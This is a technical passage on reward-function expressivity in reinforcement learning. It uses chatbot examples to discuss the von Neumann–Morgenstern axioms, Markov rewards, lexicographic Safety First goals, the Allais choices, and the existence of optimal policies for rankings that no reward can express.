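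$$v(\omega)=v(\text{worst})+u(\omega)\,\big[v(\text{best})-v(\text{worst})\big].$$

This is a positive affine change, which multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant. If A is worth 100 and C is worth 50, B must be worth 90. In both versions the gap between A and B is a quarter of the gap between B and C. Squaring the original values of 1, 0.8 and 0 would give 1, 0.64 and 0. This keeps the three responses in the same order but moves the break-even point to 64%, so the squared reward ranks some policies differently.

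The theorem determines the total reward for each trajectory but not how that reward is divided among the steps. The ranking is the same whether Dana's 0.8 comes at the end of a conversation or is split across its steps.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the choice rates fix the reward's scale, but its offset can vary from prompt to prompt. The theorem leaves the scale free and requires the same offset for every trajectory, because the relation also compares distributions over different prompts. This difference in offsets doesn't matter when we only rank policies for one population of users. The policies all face the same opening prompts, so an offset for each prompt adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

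The difference in scale is more serious, because a reward fitted to choice rates and a reward calibrated on gambles can rank policies differently. If annotators pick A over B and B over C two times in three, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are ln 4, ln 2 and 0. B is then halfway between A and C, so its break-even point is 50%, not 80%. The expected rewards are about 0.83 for P and 0.66 for Q, the reverse of Dana's order. Dana might even have made those picks herself, since the axioms don't restrict how often she picks the response she ranks higher.

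So even if someone's ranking satisfies all four axioms, as Clara's does, the Bradley–Terry model may not recover the reward behind it from their choices.

### Rewards on whole histories

Requiring a reward to represent the preference is a weak constraint if the reward may depend on the whole history. Suppose users can send ten different messages, the model can send ten different replies, and each conversation has five replies, each followed by another user message. This gives $10\times(10\times10)^5=10^{11}$ trajectories, and the reward can assign each one its own number. It can penalise a fifth reply that contradicts the first, or be positive only when the model asks exactly one clarifying question.

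Bowling and colleagues observe that the four axioms make it trivial to find a reward of this kind. Once each history has a utility u, the reward for the latest step can simply be the change in utility that it brings,

$$r(k;h)=u(h\cdot k)-u(h),$$

where k is the step and $h\cdot k$ is the history h with k added at the end. They object that computing this reward requires complete memory of the past, which an agent or an observer with limited resources may not have. Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov reward instead, which depends only on the latest step.

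For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot how much stain remover to mix for a shirt and then how much for a tablecloth. The chatbot can answer each question in metric or US units. The goal is to use the same units both times, and policies are ranked by how likely they are to do so. A reward on whole conversations can express this goal by giving 1 for matching units and 0 otherwise, so the goal satisfies all four axioms.

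No reward on single question-and-reply pairs can express a preference for answering two questions in the same units. One policy might toss a fair coin and answer both questions in metric or both in US units. A second policy might toss the coin to decide which question to answer in metric, and answer the other in US units. Only the first policy uses the same units for both answers. But under both policies each question gets a metric answer half the time, so any reward that scores each pair separately has the same expected total for both, even if it treats the two questions differently.

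### Rewards on current features

Colaço Carr and colleagues turn this observation into an exact condition. A feature map φ reduces each history to a feature, which is what the agent retains of it, such as the latest message or the last few. Let $X_t=\varphi(H_t)$ be the feature at time t and $A_t$ the action. The frequency of a feature–action pair under a trajectory distribution P is

$$f(x,a\mid P)=\frac{1}{\sum_t\gamma_t}\sum_t\gamma_t\,\Pr\nolimits_P(X_t=x,\,A_t=a).$$

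The non-negative weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each step counts. If they are all 1, the frequency is the expected share of steps at which the pair occurs. If they shrink by a constant factor at each step, later steps count for less.

A preference relation embeds through these frequencies if there is a second relation, $\preceq_\circ$, on distributions over feature–action pairs such that

$$P\preceq Q\iff f(\cdot\mid P)\preceq_\circ f(\cdot\mid Q).$$

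The goal then depends only on how often each feature–action pair occurs. By the theorem, a reward r(x, a) on these pairs expresses the goal, through the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma_t\,r(X_t,A_t)$, if and only if the goal embeds in this way and $\preceq_\circ$ satisfies the four axioms.

To prove it, Colaço Carr and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a second time, to frequencies instead of trajectories. This gives a number r(x, a) for each pair (x, a). Averaging these numbers over the frequencies gives the expected weighted total divided by $\sum_t\gamma_t$, so the average and the total rank trajectory distributions in the same order. The reward may not be unique in the earlier sense, because more than one relation on frequencies can match the same goal.

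If the feature is the current question, the goal of matching units does not embed, because the two coin-tossing policies have identical frequencies but the goal ranks one above the other. Adding the units of the first reply to the feature solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 for a second reply that matches. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal requires it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total of past rewards to the state, so that policies using only the current state can be optimal for many goals that depend on more than the average reward.

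### Memory and delay

Another approach is to keep the four axioms and add one about time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness. Suppose a trajectory τ ends in state s, and L and M are two gambles over what happens from s onwards. Memorylessness says that

$$\tau\cdot L\succsim\tau\cdot M\iff L\succsim M,$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as" and the dot joins the past to what follows. The past can't change which continuation is better. The goal of matching units violates the axiom if the state is just the current question, since after a metric reply the better continuation is metric and after a US reply it is not.

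With this axiom, two numbers for each step are enough to fix the utility of every trajectory:

$$u(k\cdot\tau)=r(k)+m(k)\,u(\tau),\qquad m(k)>0,$$

where k is now the first step, τ is whatever follows it, and an empty trajectory has utility zero. The proof uses the uniqueness result. By memorylessness, continuations have the same ranking whether or not k comes before them. Two utilities that give the same ranking of gambles can differ only by a positive affine change, and the constant and the multiplier in that change are r(k) and m(k).

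Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, which requires every multiplier to be 1. Memorylessness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a user mentions that the advice is for a hospital laundry, and this triples the importance of everything that follows without changing which continuation is better. The goal is still memoryless, but a plain sum of single-step rewards can express it only if the state records the remark. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain plain sums from a stronger axiom, additivity. Under this axiom, if two gambles contain parts with the same probability and the same beginning, replacing that beginning with another in both gambles does not change their preference order.

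Bowling and colleagues cover both cases, and discounting as well, with one axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. For any step k and any two distributions over histories P and Q,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(k)}(k\cdot P)+\frac{\gamma(k)}{1+\gamma(k)}\,Q\ \sim\ \frac{1}{1+\gamma(k)}(k\cdot Q)+\frac{\gamma(k)}{1+\gamma(k)}\,P.$$

When γ(k) is 1, each mixture gives the user one of two continuations on a fair coin toss, and under the axiom it doesn't matter which one k delays. A discount makes it worse to delay the better continuation, so the axiom changes the probabilities to compensate. For example, let the continuations be worth 10 and 2, let γ(k) be one half, and let r be the reward of k. If k delays the 10 with probability 2/3 and the 2 arrives at once with probability 1/3, the expected value is (2/3)(r + 5) + (1/3)(2). Swapping the continuations gives (2/3)(r + 1) + (1/3)(10). Both equal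 2r/3 + 4.

To get from the axiom to a reward, take Q to be the empty history, with utility zero. The two sides then simplify to

$$u(k\cdot h)=r(k)+\gamma(k)\,u(h)$$

for any history h. Bowling and colleagues let γ(k) differ from step to step within the range from 0 to 1. A single value below 1 for all steps gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 1 throughout is equivalent to additivity.

They also state that the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(k) can be any non-negative number. Strictly, the equivalence holds only for positive values. When γ(k) is zero, nothing after k matters, so placing k before two continuations turns a strict preference between them into a tie, which the original memorylessness axiom forbids. Shakerinava and colleagues fix this by adding an exception for events that end the interaction.

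These extra axioms greatly reduce how much we need to find out about a goal. In the example with ten messages and ten replies, a reward on whole conversations may need a separate calibration for each of the $10^{11}$ trajectories. The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues calibrates each message–reply pair on its own to get the step's reward, then calibrates the same pair repeated twice in a row to get its discount. This requires calibrating only about 200 outcomes.

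In RLHF for language models, however, the reward model scores complete responses, and in the token-level derivation of DPO the state includes every token so far, so a reward on the current state is already a reward on the whole history. The extra axioms are therefore not the main obstacle for language models, and goals like matching units pose no problem in principle. If a goal violates convexity or interpolation, giving the reward model more of the conversation will not help, because the theorem already allows the reward to depend on all of it.

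## What do goals look like when convexity or interpolation fails?

Erin, another developer, wants her chatbot to answer correctly. If two policies are equally likely to be correct, she prefers the more polite one, but she would not accept any extra risk of a wrong answer for politeness. Her goal is coherent and easy to state, but no reward can express it because it violates interpolation. Other goals violate convexity, or both convexity and interpolation.

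### Using one goal only to break ties

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe goals like Erin's with two functions on trajectories, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Here $u_i(P)$ is the expected value of $u_i$ under the trajectory distribution P. If $u_1(P)<u_1(Q)$, then Q is strictly better than P. If $u_1(P)=u_1(Q)$, then Q is at least as good as P exactly when $u_2(P)\le u_2(Q)$.

Suppose Erin's chatbot can give three responses: a polite correct one, a curt correct one and a wrong one. For her, $u_1$ is 1 for either correct response and 0 for the wrong one, while $u_2$ is 1 for the polite response and 0 for the other two.

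Her ranking is total and transitive, since any two pairs of numbers can be compared in this way. It is also convex. Mixing P and Q with the same third distribution M, with weight α on P and Q, shrinks both differences by the same factor:

$$u_i(\alpha P+(1-\alpha)M)-u_i(\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)M)=\alpha\,[u_i(P)-u_i(Q)].$$

A positive difference stays positive and a zero difference stays zero, so the same function decides the comparison and decides it the same way.

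Erin's preferences violate interpolation. She ranks "always polite" above "always curt", and "always curt" above "always wrong", so interpolation would require some mixture of "always polite" and "always wrong" to tie with "always curt". But any mixture with a chance of a wrong answer is less likely to be correct than "always curt" and ranks below it, and the only remaining mixture is "always polite" itself, which ranks above it. The same argument works whenever $u_1$ is not constant and some pair of distributions ties on $u_1$ but differs on $u_2$.

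An engineer might try to get round this by giving correctness a reward of 1 and politeness a bonus of 0.1. This puts the three responses in the right order, with rewards of 1.1, 1 and 0. But a policy that is polite and correct 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time then has an expected reward of 1.045, which is higher than the reward of 1 for "always curt". Erin would rank it lower. The ranking is wrong in this way whenever the chance of a wrong answer is below one in eleven. With a bonus of 0.001, it is wrong only when the chance is below about one in a thousand. Shrinking the bonus narrows this range but never eliminates it, and with no bonus, polite and curt correct answers get the same reward.

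A more complicated score, one that isn't an average over trajectories, could not represent Erin's order either. Suppose some function gave every policy a number, with higher numbers for the policies Erin prefers. For each chance w of a wrong answer, where w is below 100%, one policy is polite the rest of the time and another is curt the rest of the time. The polite one gets the higher number, so there is a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) between their two numbers. Every policy with a lower w ranks above every policy with a higher w, so these intervals don't overlap and each w has a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists. Suppes (1955) mentions the same kind of ordering, on the points of a plane, as a complete ordering that no numerical function can represent.

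### Lists of utilities

Erin's goal does have a numerical form if each response can have more than one number. Suppes was reviewing the volume in which Hausner published the theorem that provides it. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, a preference relation is total, transitive and convex if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a list of d numbers, for some d, such that

$$P\preceq Q\iff \mathbb E_P[u]\le_{\text{lex}}\mathbb E_Q[u].$$

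The lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, by the first entry in which they differ. Erin's lists are (1, 1) for the polite correct response, (1, 0) for the curt correct one and (0, 0) for the wrong one. If interpolation also holds, one entry is enough and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

The theorem does not specify how many entries a goal needs, but n − 1 are always enough for n possible trajectories. A distribution over n trajectories has only n − 1 free probabilities, and an entry that the earlier ones determine can never break a tie. So a goal over Erin's three responses never needs more than two entries.

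The theorem also determines how much we can change the lists without changing the ranking. As with an ordinary reward, we can multiply each entry by a positive number and add a constant. We can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. If Erin adds five times the correctness score to the politeness score, her lists become (1, 6), (1, 5) and (0, 0). Her ranking stays the same because the second entry matters only when two policies are equally likely to be correct. Adding politeness to correctness would change the ranking, so there is no exchange rate between the two.

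Fishburn (1971) found a simpler derivation. It groups the intervals between worse and better gambles into classes and uses these to account for the order of priority. For Erin, the step from wrong to curt and the step from curt to polite belong to different classes, so she prefers even a one-in-a-billion chance of the larger improvement to the certainty of the smaller one.

### Safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues look for a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. They single out an outcome $o^\dagger$ that is worse than any safe outcome by an unlimited amount, such as poisoning a user. Their Safety First axiom says that for any two gambles P and Q over safe outcomes and any ε greater than zero,

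$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)P\ \prec\ Q.$$

Even if P is the best safe policy and Q is the worst, Q is preferred once P carries any chance of poisoning. Interpolation fails for the same reason as it does for Erin, but Shakerinava and colleagues still assume it for gambles over safe outcomes, and they assume the other three axioms for all gambles.

Convexity then determines how to compare risky policies. Suppose one policy poisons users 1% of the time and another does so 3% of the time. Both include a 1% chance of poisoning, so we can remove it from both without changing which is better. The rest of the 1% policy is safe, while the rest of the 3% policy still includes some poisoning, so the 1% policy is better by Safety First. If both policies poison users 1% of the time, removing the shared risk leaves two safe gambles, which we can compare by ordinary expected utility.

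The resulting utility is $(0,u'(o))$ for a safe outcome $o$ and $(-1,0)$ for the unsafe one, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility on safe outcomes. For a whole policy, the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the expected utility of the policy's safe outcomes, which matters only when comparing policies with the same risk.

If the past does not affect which continuation is better, this utility can be built up from single steps. For a safe step e that doesn't end the interaction, followed by τ,

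$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

If there is a 2% chance that what follows will end in disaster, $u_1$ is −0.02 and the step's reward r(e) counts for 98% of its value. The rest of the second entry is the later utility times a positive multiplier γ(e), which works like a discount. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small map where an agent has four steps to collect rewards and leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one state, the agent gives up a large reward because the path to it is more dangerous. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so the agent goes towards the reward.

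They also compare the lexicographic method with two more common ways of handling risk, for a robot that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe area. A penalty method minimises the length of the path plus a fixed multiple of the distance inside the area, so the robot will cut through a corner if this saves enough distance. A constrained method finds the shortest path that stays within a permitted amount of risk, so the robot will use some of that allowance if that shortens the path. The lexicographic method keeps the robot out of the area whenever possible, however long the detour.

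The penalty method uses an ordinary reward, and when there are only a few options it can give the same ranking as a lexicographic goal. Suppose a developer is choosing among policies whose usefulness lies between 0 and 1, and any two unequal risks are at least 0.1 percentage points apart. A penalty of more than 1,000 times the risk will then make any difference in risk outweigh any difference in usefulness. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that simpler scalar rewards may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. But no penalty is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic ranking of all trajectory distributions, because their risks can be arbitrarily close.

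### Unacceptable risk

Ben also refuses any chance of poisoning a user, but his goal can violate convexity as well, depending on how he ranks risky policies against each other. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a goal of this kind, drawing on Jensen (2012), in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom*. Let E be the set of trajectories that involve the unacceptable event, and let P(E) be their total probability. The score of a distribution P is

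$$\varphi(P)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E_P[u] & \text{if } P(E)=0,\\[2pt] \beta\,e^{P(E)} & \text{if } P(E)>0,\end{cases}$$

where β is a negative number below every value of u. Every policy with some risk then scores below every safe policy, and a higher risk always means a lower score.

The published definition requires only that β is below every value of u, but β must also be negative. If β were 1 and the two safe responses were worth 3 and 2, always giving the poisonous recipe would score e (about 2.7) and rank above the safe response worth 2. The proof that the goal is consistent also relies on worse policies never having less risk, which requires a negative β.

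Ben's earlier scores were ln 2 for the thorough answer A, 0 for the short tip B and −5 for the poisonous recipe C, so we can set β to −6. The table compares his scores with the lists Safety First would give the same policies.

| Policy | Safety First | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0, 0.69) | 0.69 |
| Always B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 99% A, 1% C | (−0.01, 0.69) | −6.06 |
| 99% B, 1% C | (−0.01, 0) | −6.06 |
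| Always C | (−1, 0) | −16.31 |

The two goals differ only in how they rank the third and fourth policies. Safety First ranks the one with A higher because it is more useful and no more dangerous. Ben's score ranks them equally because usefulness doesn't count when there is any risk.

Convexity fails because Ben strictly prefers always A to always B, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with a 1% chance of C. Interpolation fails too, because every mixture of A and C scores either 0.69 or less than −6, so none matches B's score of 0.

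The goal is still consistent. Suppose Q is at least as good as P. Then Q has no more risk than P. If we mix each with the same M in the same proportion, Q's mixture still has no more risk than P's. Q's mixture is therefore at least as good whenever P's has some risk. If P's mixture has no risk, then P, Q and M are all safe, and expected utility determines how the mixtures rank.

Ben's goal also differs from Erin's in having a single numerical score, φ, although φ is not an expected reward.

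### When only convexity fails

A goal can also satisfy interpolation and violate only convexity. In an invented example, there are two possible trajectories, one good and one bad. An inspector gives a policy the top grade if it always produces the good one, the bottom grade if it always produces the bad one, and the same middle grade for everything in between, so a policy that produces the good one 99% of the time ties with one that produces it 1% of the time.

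The grades can be written as 1, ½ and 0, so the ranking is total and transitive. Interpolation also holds. If the middle of three policies ties with the best or the worst, we can put all the weight on the one it ties with. Otherwise the three policies have different grades, and every proper mixture of the best and the worst gets the middle grade.

To check consistency, suppose Q has at least as high a grade as P and we mix both with M. If P's mixture gets the top grade, then P and M are both certain to be good. Q must then be certain to be good too, so its mixture also gets the top grade. If Q's mixture gets the bottom grade, then Q and M are both certain to be bad. P must then be certain to be bad too, so its mixture also gets the bottom grade. In every other case, P's mixture gets at most the middle grade and Q's gets at least that.

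Convexity fails because the inspector strictly prefers certain success to a fifty-fifty gamble, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed half and half with certain failure. The mixed policies succeed with 50% and 25% probability, and both get the middle grade.

### The Allais choices

All the goals so far satisfy consistency. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate even this requirement. In the usual version, one of three events happens, with chances of 89%, 10% and 1%, and the prizes are as follows.

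| | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 1 | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Safe 2 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky 2 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose Safe 1 over Risky 1 because they don't want to risk losing a certain million, but choose Risky 2 over Safe 2 because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. Yet within each pair, both options give the same prize in the 89% case. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that convexity requires a person to ignore that case and choose the safe option both times or the risky one both times.

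To see that consistency fails too, let P be a certain million and let Q be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Safe 1 is an 11% chance of P and an 89% chance of a million, and Risky 1 is the same with Q in place of P. Safe 2 and Risky 2 are the same as Safe 1 and Risky 1, except that the 89% chance is of nothing. By totality, either Q is at least as good as P or P is at least as good as Q. If Q is at least as good, consistency implies that Risky 1 is at least as good as Safe 1. If P is at least as good, it implies that Safe 2 is at least as good as Risky 2. Anyone who strictly prefers Safe 1 to Risky 1 and Risky 2 to Safe 2 therefore violates consistency.

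Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. The Allais choices are evidence that the theory explains and predicts many people's decisions badly, but they don't settle how people ought to choose. They also provide little evidence about how annotators judge chatbots, since annotators compare single responses, not gambles.

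Goals that limit risk can also violate consistency. Suppose an operator wants the most useful policy with at most a 1% risk of harm, and ranks any policy within the limit above any policy beyond it. The operator then prefers a policy with a risk of 0.9% and a usefulness of 0.5 to one with a risk of 1.1% and a usefulness of 0.9. If we mix each half and half with a harmless policy of usefulness 0.5, the risks fall to 0.45% and 0.55%. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the preference reverses and the operator chooses the one containing the 1.1% policy, which has a usefulness of 0.7 compared with 0.5 for the other.

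### Are the axioms demands of reason?

These goals show that people can want things that no reward function can represent. But if rationality requires the axioms, a developer might be right to correct such goals instead of looking for a method that can represent them.

Totality is the hardest axiom to defend as a requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's weaker condition, that it must be possible to fill the gaps in someone's preferences without violating the other axioms. A developer who can't say whether honesty matters more than kindness would satisfy this condition as long as some coherent answer is available.

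The usual argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers a concise answer to a friendly one, a friendly one to a detailed one and a detailed one to a concise one might pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original answer, three cents poorer. The argument is not conclusive, because someone who foresees the whole series of offers could refuse the first one. It also concerns a single chooser's preferences, not a majority's.

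The hidden coin toss argument for convexity applies to the Allais choices. Suppose that before choosing, people learn whether the 89% case has occurred. If it has not, both pairs leave them with the same decision, between P and Q. Someone who planned to take Safe 1 and Risky 2 must either abandon one of those plans or base the choice on a prize that is no longer possible.

People who defend the Allais choices can answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. They count the regret as part of the outcome, so the 1% case in Risky 1 is not the same as the 1% case in Risky 2, and the choices no longer violate the axiom. This reply is weak because, with enough redescription, almost any pattern of choices satisfies convexity. A reward on trajectories also can't capture the regret, because a trajectory records what happened, not how likely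 the alternatives were. The reward therefore can't treat the same response differently depending on what else the policy might have done.

Ben's goal is a weaker objection to convexity. If a 1% risk of poisoning is unavoidable, the other 99% of users still benefit from the better answer, and it's hard to see why that benefit should be ignored. Safety First lets Ben prefer any safe policy to every risky one without ignoring it. His refusal to accept risk in exchange for usefulness is therefore a reason to give up interpolation, but not convexity.

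Jensen reports that the philosopher Larry Temkin sees reasons to reject interpolation in extreme cases, where two outcomes are nearly as good as each other and a third is far worse. For example, someone might refuse to risk death for a slightly cleaner shirt, however small the chance. But Temkin also thinks that if we accept interpolation in easy cases, where only a small loss is at stake, we can derive it for the extreme ones.

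With convexity, the derivation is short. Suppose there is a ladder of outcomes $x_0, x_1, x_2,\dots$, each slightly worse than the one before, running from a clean shirt through a faint mark and a mild rash down to death. Suppose also that each outcome ties with a fifty-fifty gamble between its two neighbours. Then $x_1\sim\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac12x_2$ and $x_2\sim\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_3$. Replacing $x_2$ in the first of these gives

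$$x_1\sim\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_3,$$

and removing the quarter share of $x_1$ from both sides leaves $x_1\sim\tfrac23x_0+\tfrac13x_3$. Repeating this down the ladder gives

$$x_1\sim\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)x_0+\frac1n\,x_n.$$

If death is a hundred steps down, a 1% chance of it is worth accepting to move up a single step. If the losses grow from step to step, the acceptable chance gets smaller but never reaches zero.

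Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, find a flaw in Temkin's argument but offer a better proof. One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the rule that lets us replace an outcome with an equally good gamble, which they call notoriously controversial. But they also derive the conclusion without this rule, from a stronger version of the axiom for easy cases. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, reaches a similar result for someone who wants to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, such a person can't accept interpolation in easy cases and also refuse to let small gains compensate for a risk of catastrophe.

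Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the best response may be to question the axiom even in easy cases, because it leads to a sorites, a paradox in which a series of harmless steps ends in an absurd conclusion. But if we reject the axiom, there must be a small step somewhere on the ladder at which the rules for trading risks change. Under Safety First, an operator might accept some chance of a severe rash in return for better answers, but no chance at all of a short hospital stay. With only two numbers per outcome, everything on the wrong side of that line is equally bad, so the hospital stay counts as much as a death. A longer list of utilities could separate them, but each new level of priority needs its own sharp line.

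A more practical objection is that absolute priority lets tiny risks outweigh any amount of usefulness. A language model gives some probability to almost every possible response unless its developers block it, so two policies will rarely have exactly the same risk. A useless policy that poisons one user in a billion ranks above an excellent policy that poisons 1.1 in a billion. On Ben's version, usefulness doesn't matter if every available policy has some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

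Treating small differences in risk as ties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three policies have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in a billion, the riskier ones are more useful, and we ignore any difference below 0.5. The 1.8 policy then beats the 1.4 policy and the 1.4 policy beats the 1.0 policy, both on usefulness, but the 1.0 policy beats the 1.8 policy on safety, so the preferences form a cycle. Rounding each risk to the nearest whole number per billion avoids the cycle, but then mixing can reverse a preference. A policy with a risk of 1.4 would rank above a more useful one with a risk of 1.6, because the risks round to 1 and 2. If each were mixed half and half with the same risk-free policy, both risks would round to 1 and the more useful mixture would rank higher.

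## Can there be a best policy when no reward expresses the goal?

Reinforcement learning normally defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward. If no reward expresses the goal, the best policy has to be defined using the ranking alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues give such a definition and prove that a best policy exists whenever the ranking is total, transitive and consistent. Their proof does not assume convexity or interpolation.

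### Best from every history

Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the trajectory distribution that results when the interaction has already reached history h and policy π chooses every action from then on. A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability in the given environment. A policy π is optimal if, for every attainable history h and every policy π′,

$$D^{\pi'}(h)\preceq D^{\pi}(h).$$

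This requires more than the best result from the start. Even if a chatbot never gives an evasive first reply, it must still respond as well as possible after one, because some other policy could have given that reply.

A total and transitive ranking may have no optimal policy, even for a single reply. Suppose a quiz host wants a chatbot to be as likely as possible to drop a hint, but ranks a 100% chance of a hint as low as a 0% chance. A 99% chance is better than 98%, and 99.9% is better still, so for every policy there is a better one.

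Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a case that fails for a different reason. In a chatbot version, the user can send two messages, $o_0$ and $o_1$, and the chatbot can reply plainly or with a joke. The conversation opens with $o_0$ and contains two replies. After each reply, the user sends $o_0$ or $o_1$ with equal probability, whatever the chatbot did. A conversation is promising if it begins with $o_0$, a plain reply and $o_0$ again. If a distribution over conversations contains only promising ones, its score is the expected number of jokes. Otherwise, its score is minus the expected number of jokes.

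From the start, no policy can guarantee a promising conversation, because the user's second message is random. Jokes therefore lower the score, so the best policy never jokes. But once the conversation is promising, every continuation is promising, and a joke raises the score. The table compares two policies that differ only in their second reply at that point.

| Second reply in a promising conversation | Score from the start | Score from that point |
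|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Joke | −0.5 | 1 |

No policy is best in both columns, so none is optimal. The ranking is total and transitive because it is based on numerical scores, but it isn't consistent. A promising conversation with one joke ranks above a promising conversation without any. If we mix each half and half with a joke-free conversation in which the user's second message was $o_1$, the order reverses, because the mixture with the joke scores −0.5 and the one without scores 0.

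More ordinary goals can fail in the same way. Suppose an operator wants the most useful policy with at most a 1% risk of harm. One user in ten asks a delicate question, and the most useful answer to it causes harm 5% of the time. Before the user asks anything, always giving that answer carries a total risk of 0.5%, so the best policy always gives it. Once the user has asked the delicate question, the risk is 5%, and the operator would want the chatbot to give that answer at most 20% of the time to stay within the 1% limit. No single policy is therefore best both before and after the question is asked.

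### Why consistency is enough

In their main theorem, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal if the ranking of distributions over attainable trajectories is total, transitive and consistent. These conditions need not hold for distributions that include trajectories the environment never produces.

The proof relies on replacing the parts of a mixture. If $A_i\preceq B_i$ for every i, then

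$$\sum_i\alpha_iA_i\preceq\sum_i\alpha_iB_i.$$

This follows from replacing one part at a time. Each replacement leaves the rest of the mixture unchanged, so by consistency it can't make the mixture worse. By transitivity, the whole series of replacements can't either. If every $B_i$ is the same distribution B, then a mixture of options no better than B is no better than B, so randomising never beats choosing the best option.

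We can build the policy π backwards. Before the last action there are finitely many options, each leading to a trajectory distribution, so one of them is at least as good as all the others, and π chooses it. We then do the same one step earlier, keeping the later choices fixed, and continue back to the start.

To check that π is optimal, suppose we already know that it is at least as good as any rival from every history with t + 1 actions. This is trivially true when no actions remain. Let h be an attainable history with t actions and π′ any rival. The rival's distribution from h is

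$$D^{\pi'}(h)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid h)\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,D^{\pi'}(h\cdot(a,o)),$$

where $\rho(o\mid h,a)$ is the probability that the environment answers action a with observation o. First replace the rival's behaviour after this step with π's. Each continuation becomes at least as good, so the mixture gets no worse. The result is a mixture of the distributions $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$, which come from taking action a at h and following π afterwards. None of these is better than the one for the action that π chose, so neither is their mixture:

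$$D^{\pi'}(h)\ \preceq\ \sum_a\pi'(a\mid h)\,D^\pi(h\cdot a)\ \preceq\ D^\pi(h).$$

So π is also best from h, and the argument can move back another step.

Erin's goal, correctness first and politeness second, illustrates the construction for a ranking that no reward expresses. When a user asks about a stain, the chatbot can answer politely at once, which works 90% of the time, or ask about the fabric first. If it asks, the user says cotton 75% of the time and wool 25%, and the chatbot then gives either polite or curt advice. Both kinds of advice always work on cotton. On wool, curt advice always works and polite advice works 96% of the time. Each option gets a pair of numbers, the chance that the advice works and the chance that it both works and is polite.

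For cotton, polite advice gets (1, 1) and curt advice (1, 0), so polite is better. For wool, polite advice gets (0.96, 0.96) and curt advice (1, 0), so curt is better. With these choices fixed, asking about the fabric gets 0.75 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.75). Answering at once gets (0.9, 0.9), so the best policy is to ask, then be polite about cotton and curt about wool.

The theorem also provides a test. A policy π is optimal if, for every attainable history h and every action a,

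$$D^\pi(h\cdot a)\preceq D^\pi(h),$$

so that no single departure from π is an improvement. Without consistency the test is unreliable. In the joke example, the policy that jokes only in promising conversations passes it at every history, but never joking is better from the start.

A consistent ranking guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but one can exist without it. The cautious operator's ranking is inconsistent, but suppose the chatbot gives only one reply and can choose between a harmless answer and a more useful one with a 5% risk. The best policy then has to randomise, giving the useful answer exactly 20% of the time.

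### The Bellman equations as a special case

When a reward r expresses the ranking, the same test gives the standard equations of reinforcement learning, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. Let $V_\pi(h)$ be the expected total reward from history h onwards under π. The distributions $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ and $D^\pi(h)$ share the same past, so the test requires that taking action a and then following π never yields more than $V_\pi(h)$. But $V_\pi(h)$ is itself an average of these yields over the actions that π might take, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Hence

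$$V_\pi(h)=\max_a\Big[r(h)+\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,V_\pi(h\cdot(a,o))\Big].$$

Conversely, every optimal policy satisfies this equation, because otherwise changing one action would improve it.

Backward induction thus works without a reward. A reward makes it easier, because a single number can stand in for a whole distribution of futures. Erin needs two numbers, and for other goals we may have to compare the distributions themselves. That could be a lot of work, since with ten possible messages, ten possible replies and five turns, there are about a billion histories at which to choose.

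### Best policies without a reward

This result and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem together imply that if a ranking is total, transitive and consistent but violates convexity or interpolation, an optimal policy exists even though no reward expresses the goal. Erin's, Ben's and the inspector's rankings are all of this kind.

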